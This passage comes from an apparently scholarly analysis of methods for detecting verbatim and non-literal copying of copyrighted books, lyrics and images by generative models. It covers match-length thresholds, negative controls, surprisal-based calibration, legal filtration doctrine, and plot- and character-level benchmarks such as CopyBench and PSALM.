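The 100-word minimum is strict because the researchers had to show from the output alone that a book was in the training data, which none of the four companies discloses. But the same minimum would discard all four short passages that the Munich judges examined one by one, the longest of which was about 75 words.

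### Where the fifty-token minimum comes from

Fifty tokens, or about 37 words, became the usual minimum partly by habit. The standard test splits 100 tokens in half, and later researchers kept the 50-token length. When a team tested ChatGPT in 2023 without access to its training data, it counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a large collection of web text. The team reasoned that a match that long is extremely unlikely unless the model has stored the text.

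Better evidence for the number came from a negative control, which runs the same test on text the model cannot have seen, so that every match is a false alarm. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in the public training data of the model OLMo 2 32B. As a control, they took 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it completed the next 10 tokens exactly, and then whether it completed the next 50.

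With 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, and the false-alarm rate was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single match, and the researchers found that its text was probably in the training data.

Predictability therefore does not explain about three quarters of the ten-token matches, but we can't tell from the matches alone which ones. That uncertainty is tolerable in an average over thousands of passages, but not for a claimant who has one short line. Requiring a match of fifty tokens removes the problem by discarding nearly every match that could be a false alarm, along with many real ones.

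The minimum length excludes many of the best-known lines in literature and music. The part of the *Gatsby* sentence that Llama supplied is ten words too short, the lines from "Männer" are 22 words too short, and a song's hook is often even shorter. Unlike the Munich court, an evaluator may not know whether the work was in the training data. In that case, the length of a fifteen-word match alone cannot prove memorization.

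Memorization researchers readily accept this loss. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that they prefer missing real cases to reporting false ones, a preference they adopted from security research. They call this conservative, which is accurate for claims that a model stores a particular text, but a lyricist whose copied chorus falls below the minimum might disagree.

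### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used a much lower threshold, counting runs of five words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further on a small set of texts, to expand a plot summary into a passage in a given author's style. For some tests they fine-tuned a model on an author's books, holding one back. For others they fine-tuned it only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it on books by 32 other writers.

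They cut each test book into excerpts, mostly of 300 to 500 words, and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at half its length. Then they gave the fine-tuned model each summary 100 times and asked for the passage. Their measure, bmc@5, is the share of the book's words that belong to a run of five or more words found in any of the outputs. To avoid counting text that the summary had supplied, they removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt.

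Testing three models on 81 books gave 243 scores, the highest between 85% and 90%. The average was 35% after fine-tuning on other books by the same author and 49% after fine-tuning only on Murakami. The longest unbroken copies were more than 460 words long.

Cooper published his critique in September 2026, after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked him about citing the study. He accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but objects to the coverage scores, which readers see next to the long runs and may assume are equally well supported.

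He argues that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, and pooling weak matches from 100 attempts per excerpt does not make them strong. The software also splits words at apostrophes, so a match it counts as five words can contain fewer. In 24 of the 243 results, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20% to 51% although no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with its excerpt.

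Cooper says in a note that the count of long runs may have missed some in the 24 results. The count compared each output only with the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce, while bmc@5 compared it with the entire book. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often reproduce a different part of the book from the one in the prompt. Among GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 40% came from elsewhere in the book.

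Cooper's other main objection is that the prompt may leak the answer. In his invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who decides with his companion Sam to go down to the marsh. A competent model could write the book's eight words just by following the summary. Because the summary and the book never share five words in a row, the trimming step removes nothing, and all eight words count as memorized.

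A negative control would show how much this matters. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues had instead changed the fine-tuning data to synthetic stories. They tested those models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and reported that extraction almost disappeared. The table gives the coverage scores, which Cooper looked up, and the longest run in a single output.

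| Model tested on *The Handmaid's Tale* | bmc@5 | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, before fine-tuning | 6.3% | 18 words |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 words |

He argues that if a score of 19.4% counts as close to zero in a control, the same score in the main experiment cannot mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book. GPT-4o's score tripled while its longest run stayed the same, which suggests that much of the increase came from short matches. The Gemini and DeepSeek rows are harder to interpret, because runs of 64 and 90 words are copying by any standard. Those models had probably memorized parts of the novel, so the synthetic stories were not a clean control for them.

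Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Their abstract on the conference website still describes the result of synthetic fine-tuning as "near-zero extraction", but a later version of the paper claims only that it led to far less extraction. That version also includes two checks relevant to the dispute, which may or may not have been a response to it.

To check whether the summaries leaked the excerpts' wording, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each summary resembled its excerpt, using ROUGE-L and three other measures, and compared this with the longest run the model reproduced. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the long runs, though Cooper had never said that it did. It does little to settle whether leakage explains the short runs.

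The other check estimates how much of the matching is coincidence. They scored the 30 books from their same-author tests against unrelated books, which gave an average of 0.9%, and then against the models' outputs for unrelated books, which gave 11.1%. Only the second number is a fair comparison, because those outputs contain about 100 times as much text as a book and so offer far more chances to match. It is nearly a third of the average score after same-author fine-tuning and a little under a quarter of the average after fine-tuning on Murakami. But it is probably too low, because summaries of unrelated books don't give the models the right names and events. Nobody has yet published the control that Cooper asked for.

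Liu and colleagues also note that the three models reproduce largely the same words of the same books, and infer that the models share training sources. But all three worked from the same summaries, and phrases that are easy for one model to predict are easy for the others, so short matches would overlap even if the models had not memorized the same text.

A false-alarm rate of 11%, or even 28%, cannot plausibly produce a score of 85%, so the books at the top of the list were almost certainly memorized in large part. Scores of 20% or 30% could be mostly coincidence and leakage, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much. None of the scores shows that the outputs could replace a book, because the matching fragments are scattered through other text and a reader would need the book to put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost more than $11,000.

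He objects to uncalibrated short matches. In another note he concedes that short matches could in principle together support a valid claim of memorization, if a suitable negative control shows how many to expect by chance.

### Using improbability in place of length

The expected number of chance matches can also be calculated. If a phrase has a surprisal of S bits and there are N positions in the outputs where it could begin, it should turn up by chance about

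E = N × 2^(−S)

times. A book of 300 excerpts, with 100 outputs for each and about 400 words in each output, gives N = 12 million. A given five-word phrase with a surprisal of 25 bits, or five bits a word, would then appear about 0.36 times by chance, so finding it once is no evidence of copying. Another five-word phrase with a surprisal of 60 bits would appear about 10^−11 times. A measure like bmc@5 gives the two phrases equal weight.

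These figures apply to a phrase chosen in advance. An evaluator who searches for every phrase in a 100,000-word book has about 100,000 chances to find a match. If every phrase had a surprisal of 25 bits, the search would turn up around 36,000 chance matches. To keep the expected number of chance matches below one in a hundred for the whole search, a phrase needs a surprisal of about 47 bits. Five words would be enough if each were as unexpected as "submarine" after "once upon a", at ten bits each. Most five-word phrases would fall short, but some of those that make a line memorable could reach 47 bits.

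The reference model that supplies the probabilities must not have seen the work, or even quotations from it. If it has, it gives the phrase a high probability, the surprisal comes out too low, and real copying looks like chance. It should also write about as well as the model under test and in a similar style. A weaker reference model overestimates surprisal, which makes coincidences look like copying. An error of two bits per word changes the estimated probability of a five-word phrase by a factor of about 1,000. This makes no practical difference if the phrase's surprisal is 60 bits, but at 25 bits it determines whether the phrase counts as copied.

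Surprisal must also take the prompt into account. The Frodo phrase might have 60 bits of surprisal in a story about something else but only 12 after a summary that mentions Frodo, Sam and the marsh. The 100 outputs written from that summary contain about 40,000 positions, so the phrase should appear about 40,000 × 2^(−12) ≈ 10 times without any memorization. The expected number of appearances should therefore be the sum of 2^(−S) over all positions, where S is the phrase's surprisal given the text before that position.

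Because so much rests on the reference model, an evaluator should check the calculation against a negative control, or use the control to set the threshold directly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues give a procedure for this. They calculate q for a suspect passage and for N similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and then work out

p-value = (1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

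With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, a suspect passage has to score higher than the 50th-best unseen one. The method works with any kind of prompt, since a prompt that gives away the answer raises the scores of the unseen passages too. For example, when instructed to repeat a text, OLMo 2 reproduced seen and unseen passages equally often, so the test would not indicate memorization. The 1% rate applies to each passage separately, so an evaluator who tests 10,000 unmemorized passages should expect about 100 false alarms.

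Calibration can also detect more memorized text than exact matching. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could identify 2.64% of the 50-token Wikipedia passages as memorized, although the model completed only 0.74% of them exactly in the ordinary test.

They applied the same idea to books by pairing each one with a later book by the same author that the model had not seen. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most predictable 50-token passage in the unseen books had a probability between 10^−27 and 10^−21, which is a surprisal of 70 to 90 bits. They treated any more probable passage in the older book as evidence of memorization. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They found almost no memorization of a fourth book, *Killer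 Instinct*.

But no user would see most of that text. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 tries to produce, which at a thousand tries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 tries, a user could get only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. That 12.3% is relevant to what users can obtain, while the higher figure is relevant to whether the model itself contains a copy, a question on which courts in Munich and London disagreed.

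### Unseen text and famous lines

An evaluator who has found an improbable match can still be misled in two ways. The first is that models can complete text they never saw, as Pythia did with the list of medical abbreviations. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues give a newer example, using a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method's inventors had reported success with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then made the same model produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after its training had ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but the method can't show this, because it also works on text the model never saw.

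Some researchers have concluded from such cases that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization in general. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues think this goes too far. They suspect that some of the supposedly unseen text had near-duplicates in the training data, and they argue that one procedure's failure does not discredit another that was calibrated against unseen text.

The second problem is that people quote famous lines in many places, so a match does not identify the copy that the model learned from. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues ran their book test on Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 had a high probability of reproducing only four short passages from Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations. One came from the King James Bible and another from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Llama 3.1, which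 was trained on Coates's book, also had a high probability of reproducing these passages, but nobody can tell from the match whether it learned them from the book.

Longer matches better indicate the source. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, each with several trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. When the search required identical text, about 90% of the very longest runs were missing. When it ignored capitals and punctuation, the missing share fell sharply, and only about 13% of runs longer than 150 words were in neither collection. The researchers also found 80 of their 81 books in pirated collections. This makes those collections a likely source but does not prove that the models' text came from them, and the researchers could not search everything on the web. The models reproduced more of the books that were more popular with readers.

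For an infringement claim over an output, it may not matter whether the model learned a line from the novel or from a fan's website, since the novelist wrote the words either way. The source matters more for a claim that a company trained on pirated books. For both claims, an evaluator has to check who wrote the words. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* as an unseen book to compare with *The Hunger Games*, they first had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already learned.

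## Setting aside what is commonplace

A match can be too improbable to be a coincidence and still contain nothing the claimant owns. For example, one passage that Phi 4 could reproduce from Ta-Nehisi Coates's book came from the King James Bible. Before weighing what a model copied, an evaluator has to remove quotations, stock phrases, standard forms and images found in every work of a given type. Without this step, a romance that shared fifty conventional phrases with another would score higher than one that copied the single sentence readers remember the book for.

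### How American courts filter

American judges use several overlapping doctrines to exclude such material. *Scènes à faire* covers elements that people expect from a genre. Merger applies when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that owning one would amount to owning the idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), merger defeated a claim over the text of a sweepstakes promotion, although the court thought the wording original. Judges also deny protection to clichés. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens* (1998), a company was free to use the song line "You've Got to Stand for Something" because the phrase was already common.

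The best-known procedure comes from Judge Walker's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Computer Associates sold a scheduling program for IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for whichever of three operating systems a customer had. Claude Arney, a Computer Associates programmer, left for the rival firm Altai with the ADAPTER source code and, without telling Altai, used it to write about 30% of a similar component called OSCAR. Altai learned of this when Computer Associates sued, then locked Arney's copy away and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied sections. Altai accepted liability for the first version, with damages of $364,444, but Computer Associates argued that the rewritten version still copied ADAPTER's structure.

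The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, first described ADAPTER at several levels of generality, from the code up to the program's overall purpose (abstraction). At each level it removed whatever followed from ideas, efficiency or outside constraints, and anything in the public domain (filtration). It then compared the remainder with OSCAR (comparison). Most of the disputed similarities came from the need to work with IBM's operating systems, and Altai won on the rewritten version.

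Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) report in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* that the Tenth Circuit uses the method in all its copyright cases, and that other courts have filtered advertisements, buildings and dolls in similar ways. But the method includes no measure of how common an element must be before a court removes it. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, complained that the opinion failed to establish a coherent doctrine.

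A court can also filter too much. In *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs*, the Second Circuit warned that if judges examined every element separately, they might decide that no painting is original because painters have used all the colours before. Copyright can protect an original arrangement of ordinary parts, so an evaluator has to test the combination as well as the parts.

### How much information the original supplied

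Scheffler and colleagues leave abstraction and filtration to the court and replace the comparison with a number. Call the original work x and the accused work y. The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can, P, that produces y with free access to x. The defendant writes a program, R, that produces y without the protected parts of x. Both programs can freely use the background, bg, which contains the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant works the parties agree on. Then

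derivation similarity = C(R, y | bg) − C(P, y | bg, x)

where C is the length of the program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The running-time term penalizes a short program that simply tries every possible text until it reaches the right one. If the protected parts of x are no help in producing y, the result is about zero. If y is an exact copy of x, it is the full cost of producing y from the background alone.

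Scheffler and colleagues apply the formula to *Feist v. Rural* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that Rural's alphabetical telephone directory was not original enough to protect. Feist's directory had 46,878 listings, 1,309 identical to Rural's. They put nearly all of Rural's book in the background, along with every name, address and number in the state. Both programs still have to specify which entries to print, but Rural's book gives P nothing that R lacks. The two programs therefore come out nearly equal under the formula, which is consistent with the Court's ruling.

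The formula handles merger without a special rule. If an idea has only eight reasonable wordings, R can list them and pick one using about three bits, so copying the wording saves P almost no bits. The formula also avoids the *Knitwaves* problem. Although a novel consists of dictionary words, adding a dictionary to the background does not reduce the number of bits needed to write the novel. Looking up one entry among 400,000 to a million takes 19 or 20 bits, whereas Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the information in an English word at about 12 bits.

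Scheffler and colleagues report agreement with every ruling they tested, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they reasoned about the sizes of the programs instead of writing them and took the contents of the background from the courts' own findings. In *Feist*, putting the directory in the background decides the case before anyone compares two programs. They acknowledge that filtration remains a legal task and that nobody can compute the theoretical minimum in general. They also acknowledge that a party could put a disguised copy of y in the background, and they rely on the opposing side to object.

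Scheffler and colleagues also say that the difference measures how important the copying was, which is only partly true. Counting bits is better than counting words because predictable text adds few bits, but the total still grows with length, and the formula ignores the role the passage plays in the original. They discuss *Southco v. Kanebridge*, a case over part numbers for screws, in which the court compared the numbers to short phrases, which copyright does not protect. They infer that a difference no larger than a phrase should not count as infringement. That cut-off would also excuse printing "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug.

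For images, *CopyJudge* (2025) automates the earlier steps as well. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, break an image into elements such as composition and colour pattern and discard the unprotected ones. Several models debate how similar the remaining elements are, and another gives a final score. The filtering therefore depends on how accurately the models identify unprotected elements.

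### Using a generative model to find what is common

A generative model tends to produce whatever was frequent in its training data. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this bias to estimate genericity, or how common an expression is across many works. The paper offers demonstrations but no formula. The researchers trained an image model on 10,000 pictures, each showing two or ten circles. The model could draw other numbers of circles, but it favoured two and ten.

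They also masked part of an image and had Stable Diffusion fill the gap. It replaced a dog on a bench with an empty bench, and the apple in René Magritte's *The Son of Man* with a man's face, usually even when the prompt named the painting. Both replacements are commonplace, unlike Magritte's apple.

Their text examples are less convincing. Given "put words in someone's", the language model GPT-2 gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. Given "play it by", it gave "yourself" a probability of 0.37, higher than that of "ear". Both are stock phrases, so anyone who relied on GPT-2's top choice would have classed "play it by ear" as unusual.

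Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, supply a formula. To score a creation c, they choose a prompt x that describes its general type, draw n samples y1 to yn from a model, and average the distances:

originality(c | x) ≈ [d(c, y1) + d(c, y2) + … + d(c, yn)] / n

An image-analysis model such as CLIP produces a numerical description of each image, and the distance d between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their descriptions. A creation that resembles the generative model's usual outputs gets a low score.

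One test compared pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh with 40 samples per prompt from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. Mario scored well above the model's typical output for "a mustachioed character", but his score fell as the prompt added the red hat, blue overalls and white gloves. The prompt serves the same purpose as the abstraction step in *Altai*, because an evaluator concedes that every feature included in it is part of the idea. A defendant will therefore want a longer prompt than a claimant will.

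Chiba-Okabe and Su also used the score to choose outputs. They drew 40 images for the most detailed prompts and kept the one with the lowest originality, which tended to exclude the images closest to Mario and Pooh. This supports using the score as a rough filter for whole images, but the score does not identify which feature of an image is original.

### Comparing whole bodies of work

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, compare two collections instead of two works, for example a model's pictures and a set of human paintings. They convert every work into a list of numbers and use a similarity function, k, that is close to 1 for nearly identical works and close to 0 for very different ones. Their statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

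MMD² = average k within collection A + average k within collection B − 2 × average k between A and B

The result is positive if the works in each collection resemble one another more than they resemble the works in the other. To see whether it could be due to chance, the researchers pool the works, divide them at random 500 times, and count how often a random division scores at least as high as the real one. They call the collections distinct if the resulting p-value is below 0.01.

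The test needed only about six images per group to distinguish handwritten digits at least 95% of the time, and between 7 and 15 abstracts per group to distinguish patents in different technical fields. Mukherjee and Chang then compared human art in ten styles with pictures from two early image models. The test separated human from generated art in every style, although people in an earlier study could tell the two apart only about 58% of the time.

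They conclude that the models mostly do not regurgitate. The test cannot establish this by itself, because a model that kept reproducing the same ten Monets would also differ from Monet's work as a whole. They also ran a separate search for copies, which flagged 7 of 5,000 generated images, but on inspection none was a real copy. That search covered only 2,500 human paintings, so it would have missed a copy of any other painting.

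They say the test can miss individual copies. If a model regurgitates in one answer out of a thousand, the other 999 determine the result, so they also recommend searching for copied items. The size of the statistic also depends on the method. With CLIP's numerical descriptions, the average for Stable Diffusion against human art is 0.837 in one analysis and 0.235 in another, and it falls to 0.047 with descriptions from Stable Diffusion's own image encoder. All three results were statistically significant, but an evaluator cannot treat the number as an absolute measure of originality.

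For filtering, the test can help show whether a songwriter's catalogue stands apart from its genre, but not whether the particular chorus that a chatbot copied is distinctive.

### Discounting two five-word phrases

Suppose a generated lyric shares two phrases with a 256-word song, "put words in my mouth" and "put winter in my mouth". The table gives invented but plausible surprisals, in bits, under a reference model that was not trained on the song.

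| Phrase | put | words / winter | in | my | mouth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Unusual | 6 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 31 |

The totals approximate the number of bits needed to write each phrase without the song. Given the song, a program needs only a starting position (one of 256, or 8 bits) and a length of up to eight words (3 bits), so it can copy either phrase in 11 bits. Leaving aside running time and fixed overheads, having the song saves 12 − 11 = 1 bit on the stock phrase and 31 − 11 = 20 bits on the unusual one. The stock phrase is therefore almost entirely discounted, while the unusual one keeps about two thirds of its weight. Its 31 bits would be too few to rule out a chance match in a search of a whole book, but filtering begins after other evidence has settled whether the match was due to chance.

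Average distance works less well here. Suppose the reference model writes ten lines about being misquoted, of which four contain the stock phrase and six share no words with either phrase. If distance is the share of the five words that differ, the stock phrase scores (4 × 0 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.60. The unusual phrase differs from the stock phrase by one word in five, so it scores (4 × 0.2 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.68. The scores are close because the six unrelated lines add 0.60 to both. A distance that accounted for meaning might separate the phrases further, but surprisal suits short text better.

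### Rare material that nobody owns

All these methods treat rarity as a sign of originality, but many rare things are not original. Rural had planted fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers, and Feist reproduced four of them. If each had a random seven-digit telephone number, the numbers alone would carry about 93 bits. The listings are excellent evidence of copying, but most courts treat invented facts that are presented as real like any other facts and do not protect them. Spelling mistakes, dates and the names of real people cause the same problem.

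Scheffler and colleagues place the listings in the background, where both programs can use them without adding to their own length. An evaluator who uses surprisal can similarly give the reference model the facts before it scores the passage. A plain account of Nixon's illness would make the names and the hospital predictable, so most of the remaining surprisal would come from Ford's wording. Errors should count as evidence of copying but not toward the value of what was copied.

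Chiba-Okabe and Su leave novelty, ingenuity and artistic merit out of their score, arguing that copyright law does not directly consider them. That is an adequate reply to critics who want the score to reward good art, but it does not help with a telephone number, which is distinctive but involves no creativity.

### When a work made its own phrases common

The opposite error is to count an original work as common because it is famous. Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024), in *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, measure an image's originality by how many specially trained tokens Stable Diffusion needs to reconstruct it, on the theory that familiar images need fewer. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* needs only one, so it counts as common. Magritte's apple looked original in the masking experiment, so the two methods gave opposite results for two famous paintings.

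Chiba-Okabe and Su report a similar failure. With the prompt "an Italian plumber", Mario scored as less original than SDXL's typical output, probably because the phrase is so closely tied to him that the model mostly drew characters like him. Their remedy is meant to prevent copies, not to measure originality. They have a language model rewrite the prompt in several ways, and they also tell the image model what to avoid, which requires someone to recognize the character first.

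Hacohen and colleagues accept part of this result. They argue that a model's familiarity with an expression is informative because expression that everyone adopts can lose protection. They add that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated copies from the training data and update the data regularly. But removing duplicate files leaves quotations, parodies and fan art in the data. A filter that discounted every well-known line would remove the lines that matter most to the works they come from.

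Dated reference collections can separate phrases that a work made common from clichés that its author borrowed. A model trained only on text from before the release of E.T. in 1982 should assign "E.T. phone home" a very low probability, while almost any current model can complete it, which suggests that the film made the phrase common. A phrase that was already predictable before the work appeared is a borrowed cliché. Forensic musicologists make the same check when they search for earlier melodies. Scoring the phrase again as of the date of the alleged copying would show how far it had spread by then, but how widespread it must become before it loses protection is a legal question.

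### Choosing the reference corpus

The choice of collection can change the result even when the dates are right. A phrase that is rare in general web text may be routine in country songs or legal contracts. Mukherjee and Chang say that choosing the reference class is a matter for legal argument. They also warn that a party could pick prompts to skew the sample, and that CLIP may represent non-Western artistic traditions poorly because it learned mostly from Western internet images. Scheffler and colleagues require the parties to agree on the background in advance, which may be especially difficult in a lawsuit. If the parties cannot agree, an evaluator can score the passage against each side's collection and report whether the conclusion changes.

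For the four lines from "Männer", the result depends on what the evaluator searches for. A search of earlier German lyrics might find no other song with those fifteen words. A search for verses that repeat their first word and keep the same sentence pattern would probably find many, since this is one of the oldest devices in poetry. The first result would support the Munich court's finding of creativity, and the second would weaken one of the reasons the court gave for it. It is harder to check whether the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility was also commonplace, because other songwriters could have expressed it in entirely different words.

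## Assessing copied plot, character and style

A model can copy a novel without repeating any of its sentences. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B for an original story and supplied the opening, in which Atticus Finch, Scout's father, has to defend Tom Robinson, a black man accused of raping a white woman. The model retold Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In its story, the town turns against Atticus, he argues a strong case, an all-white jury convicts Tom anyway, and Tom dies trying to escape from prison.

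Lee's narrator tells the story in the first person and past tense, while the model's summary is in the third person and present tense, so the two can hardly share a run of 20 words. Coverage and near-verbatim recall would almost certainly be zero. ROUGE-L would be slightly above zero but no more useful. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B continue passages from books published after its training data ended. The continuations had an average ROUGE-L of 0.11 against the real text, and none scored above 0.20. A retelling that scored 0.11 would therefore look like the work of a model that had never seen the book.

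Non-literal copying of this kind has long counted as infringement. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote that copyright must protect more than the exact text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations." But he also thought a plot or character could be too general for anyone to own. The playwright lost because the film shared little with her play beyond a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. An evaluator therefore has to find the shared plot and characters and judge how specific they are.

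### Counting shared events and characters

CopyBench was an early attempt to do the first part automatically. Chen and colleagues chose 118 in-copyright novels that have plot summaries in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. GPT-4 turned each summary into a list of about 20 events and a list of characters. The researchers used each novel's first five events as story openings and asked models to continue each opening as an original story of about 500 words, with three versions of the prompt. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, then checked each story for every event on the list. A character counted if their name appeared in the story but not in the prompt. A story counted as copying events if it passed a threshold of five, and as copying characters if it passed a threshold of three.

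The researchers tested literal copying separately. They gave models 200 words from a book and counted an answer as copying if it scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-L against the next 50 words. The table shows the share of answers that counted as copying.

| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, blocked from repeating the books' wording | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
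| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The text filter in the third row rejected any token that would complete a phrase from the books. It removed nearly all the literal copying but left the shared events and characters almost unchanged. Training Llama 3 70B to follow instructions reduced all three copying rates. After the same kind of training, Mixtral 8x7B's literal copying fell from 1.0% to 0.1%, but its event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%.

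The table's columns are not comparable. In the literal test, models had to continue a famous book, while in the other they had to write something original, and the researchers chose each threshold separately. The table therefore doesn't show that a model copies characters more often than sentences.

CopyBench also handles the *Mockingbird* retelling badly. The retelling contains four of the listed events and no new names, so it falls below both thresholds and does not count as copying. One of the four events, Atticus taking the case, was already in the opening but still counts, because the researchers discounted names that the prompt supplied but not events. Two more, the town's hostility and the conviction, follow almost automatically from the premise. Tom's death during an escape attempt is much more specific to Lee's novel, but it counts for no more than the others.

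Matching names is crude too. The list for *Mockingbird* includes Tom, Jack, Bob and Alexandra, so an unrelated story with characters of those names would count as copying. The test would also miss the resemblance in a story that renamed Atticus but kept everything else about him. Chen and colleagues took the idea of scoring events and characters partly from the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, but their test ignores the sequence of events and the interplay of characters, which he described in 1945 as the protected pattern of a work.

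People read 82 of the stories to check the automatic scores. They confirmed only 68% of the events that Flan-T5-XL reported, and the model detected 87% of the events that the readers found. It therefore reported about 1.3 events for every one the readers found. The sample deliberately included many stories with high scores, so false reports probably make up a larger share in the full set, where most stories resemble the novel very little. The name check was far more accurate, with corresponding figures of 93% and 95%. The study also lacks a negative control, such as continuations of the same openings by a model that had never seen the novels.

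Later work has not settled how to score this kind of copying. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model is about to copy, using the model's internal state before it writes anything. They tested it on copied events and characters as well as literal text, but say that paraphrase and conceptual similarity still need clearer standards. Overlap screens remain common but find little. In *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, a screen for shared runs of words flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons between generated and human stories, or 0.70%. The screen was meant to catch memorized wording and would miss a story like the *Mockingbird* retelling.

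### Asking a language model the legal questions

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) uses a language model's judgement instead of counting. Its framework, PSALM, gives the model two texts and a series of questions based on EU copyright law. Six evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. Four more cover parody, pastiche, quotation and stock material, the last by judging how generic the material is.

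Each evaluator divides its concept into sub-questions. These are the ones for plot, with the weight each receives in the final judgement:

| Sub-question | What the judge model compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Event sequence | Specific events and how one causes another | Highest |
| Story architecture | Acts, framing devices, interwoven subplots | Highest |
| Conflict | Obstacles and how the conflict escalates | Moderate |
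| Turning points | Twists and revelations | Moderate |
| Time | Chronology, flashbacks, pacing | Lower |
| Convergence | How the threads come together and resolve | Lowest |

For each sub-question, the judge model receives a definition, a list of things to compare and five labels to choose from, ranging from clearly different to near-identical. A final instruction gives it the six answers and their weights as percentages, and the judge model picks one of five overall verdicts, which correspond to scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The percentages guide this choice, but the judge model does not calculate a weighted average.

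A judge following these instructions should rate the event sequence of the *Mockingbird* retelling as similar, because the charge, trial, verdict and death come in Lee's order. It should rate the architecture lower, because Lee interweaves the trial with the children's fascination with their reclusive neighbour Boo Radley, whom the retelling leaves out. These two ratings describe the copying better than "four events, no characters" does.

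Scharrenberg and Sun set the weights by judgement rather than by fitting them to decided cases, and they acknowledge that other lawyers might reasonably choose different ones. They gave more weight to features that courts and commentators emphasize and that literary theory defines clearly, and less to features that a genre tends to dictate. For plot, they rely mainly on *Nichols* and later American decisions, although PSALM is meant to reflect EU law.

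Combining the answers into one verdict can also hide important copying. Suppose a generated detective story takes only the ingenious solution of a novel, and turning points carry 15% of the weight. If the sub-question on turning points scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a strict weighted average would be 0.15, halfway between "clearly different" and "somewhat different". Under the EU court's decision in *Mio*, however, a different overall impression does not excuse taking a recognizable creative element. Evaluators using PSALM should therefore report the answers to the sub-questions, which Scharrenberg and Sun record but leave out of the score.

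### The experiment on Dutch literature

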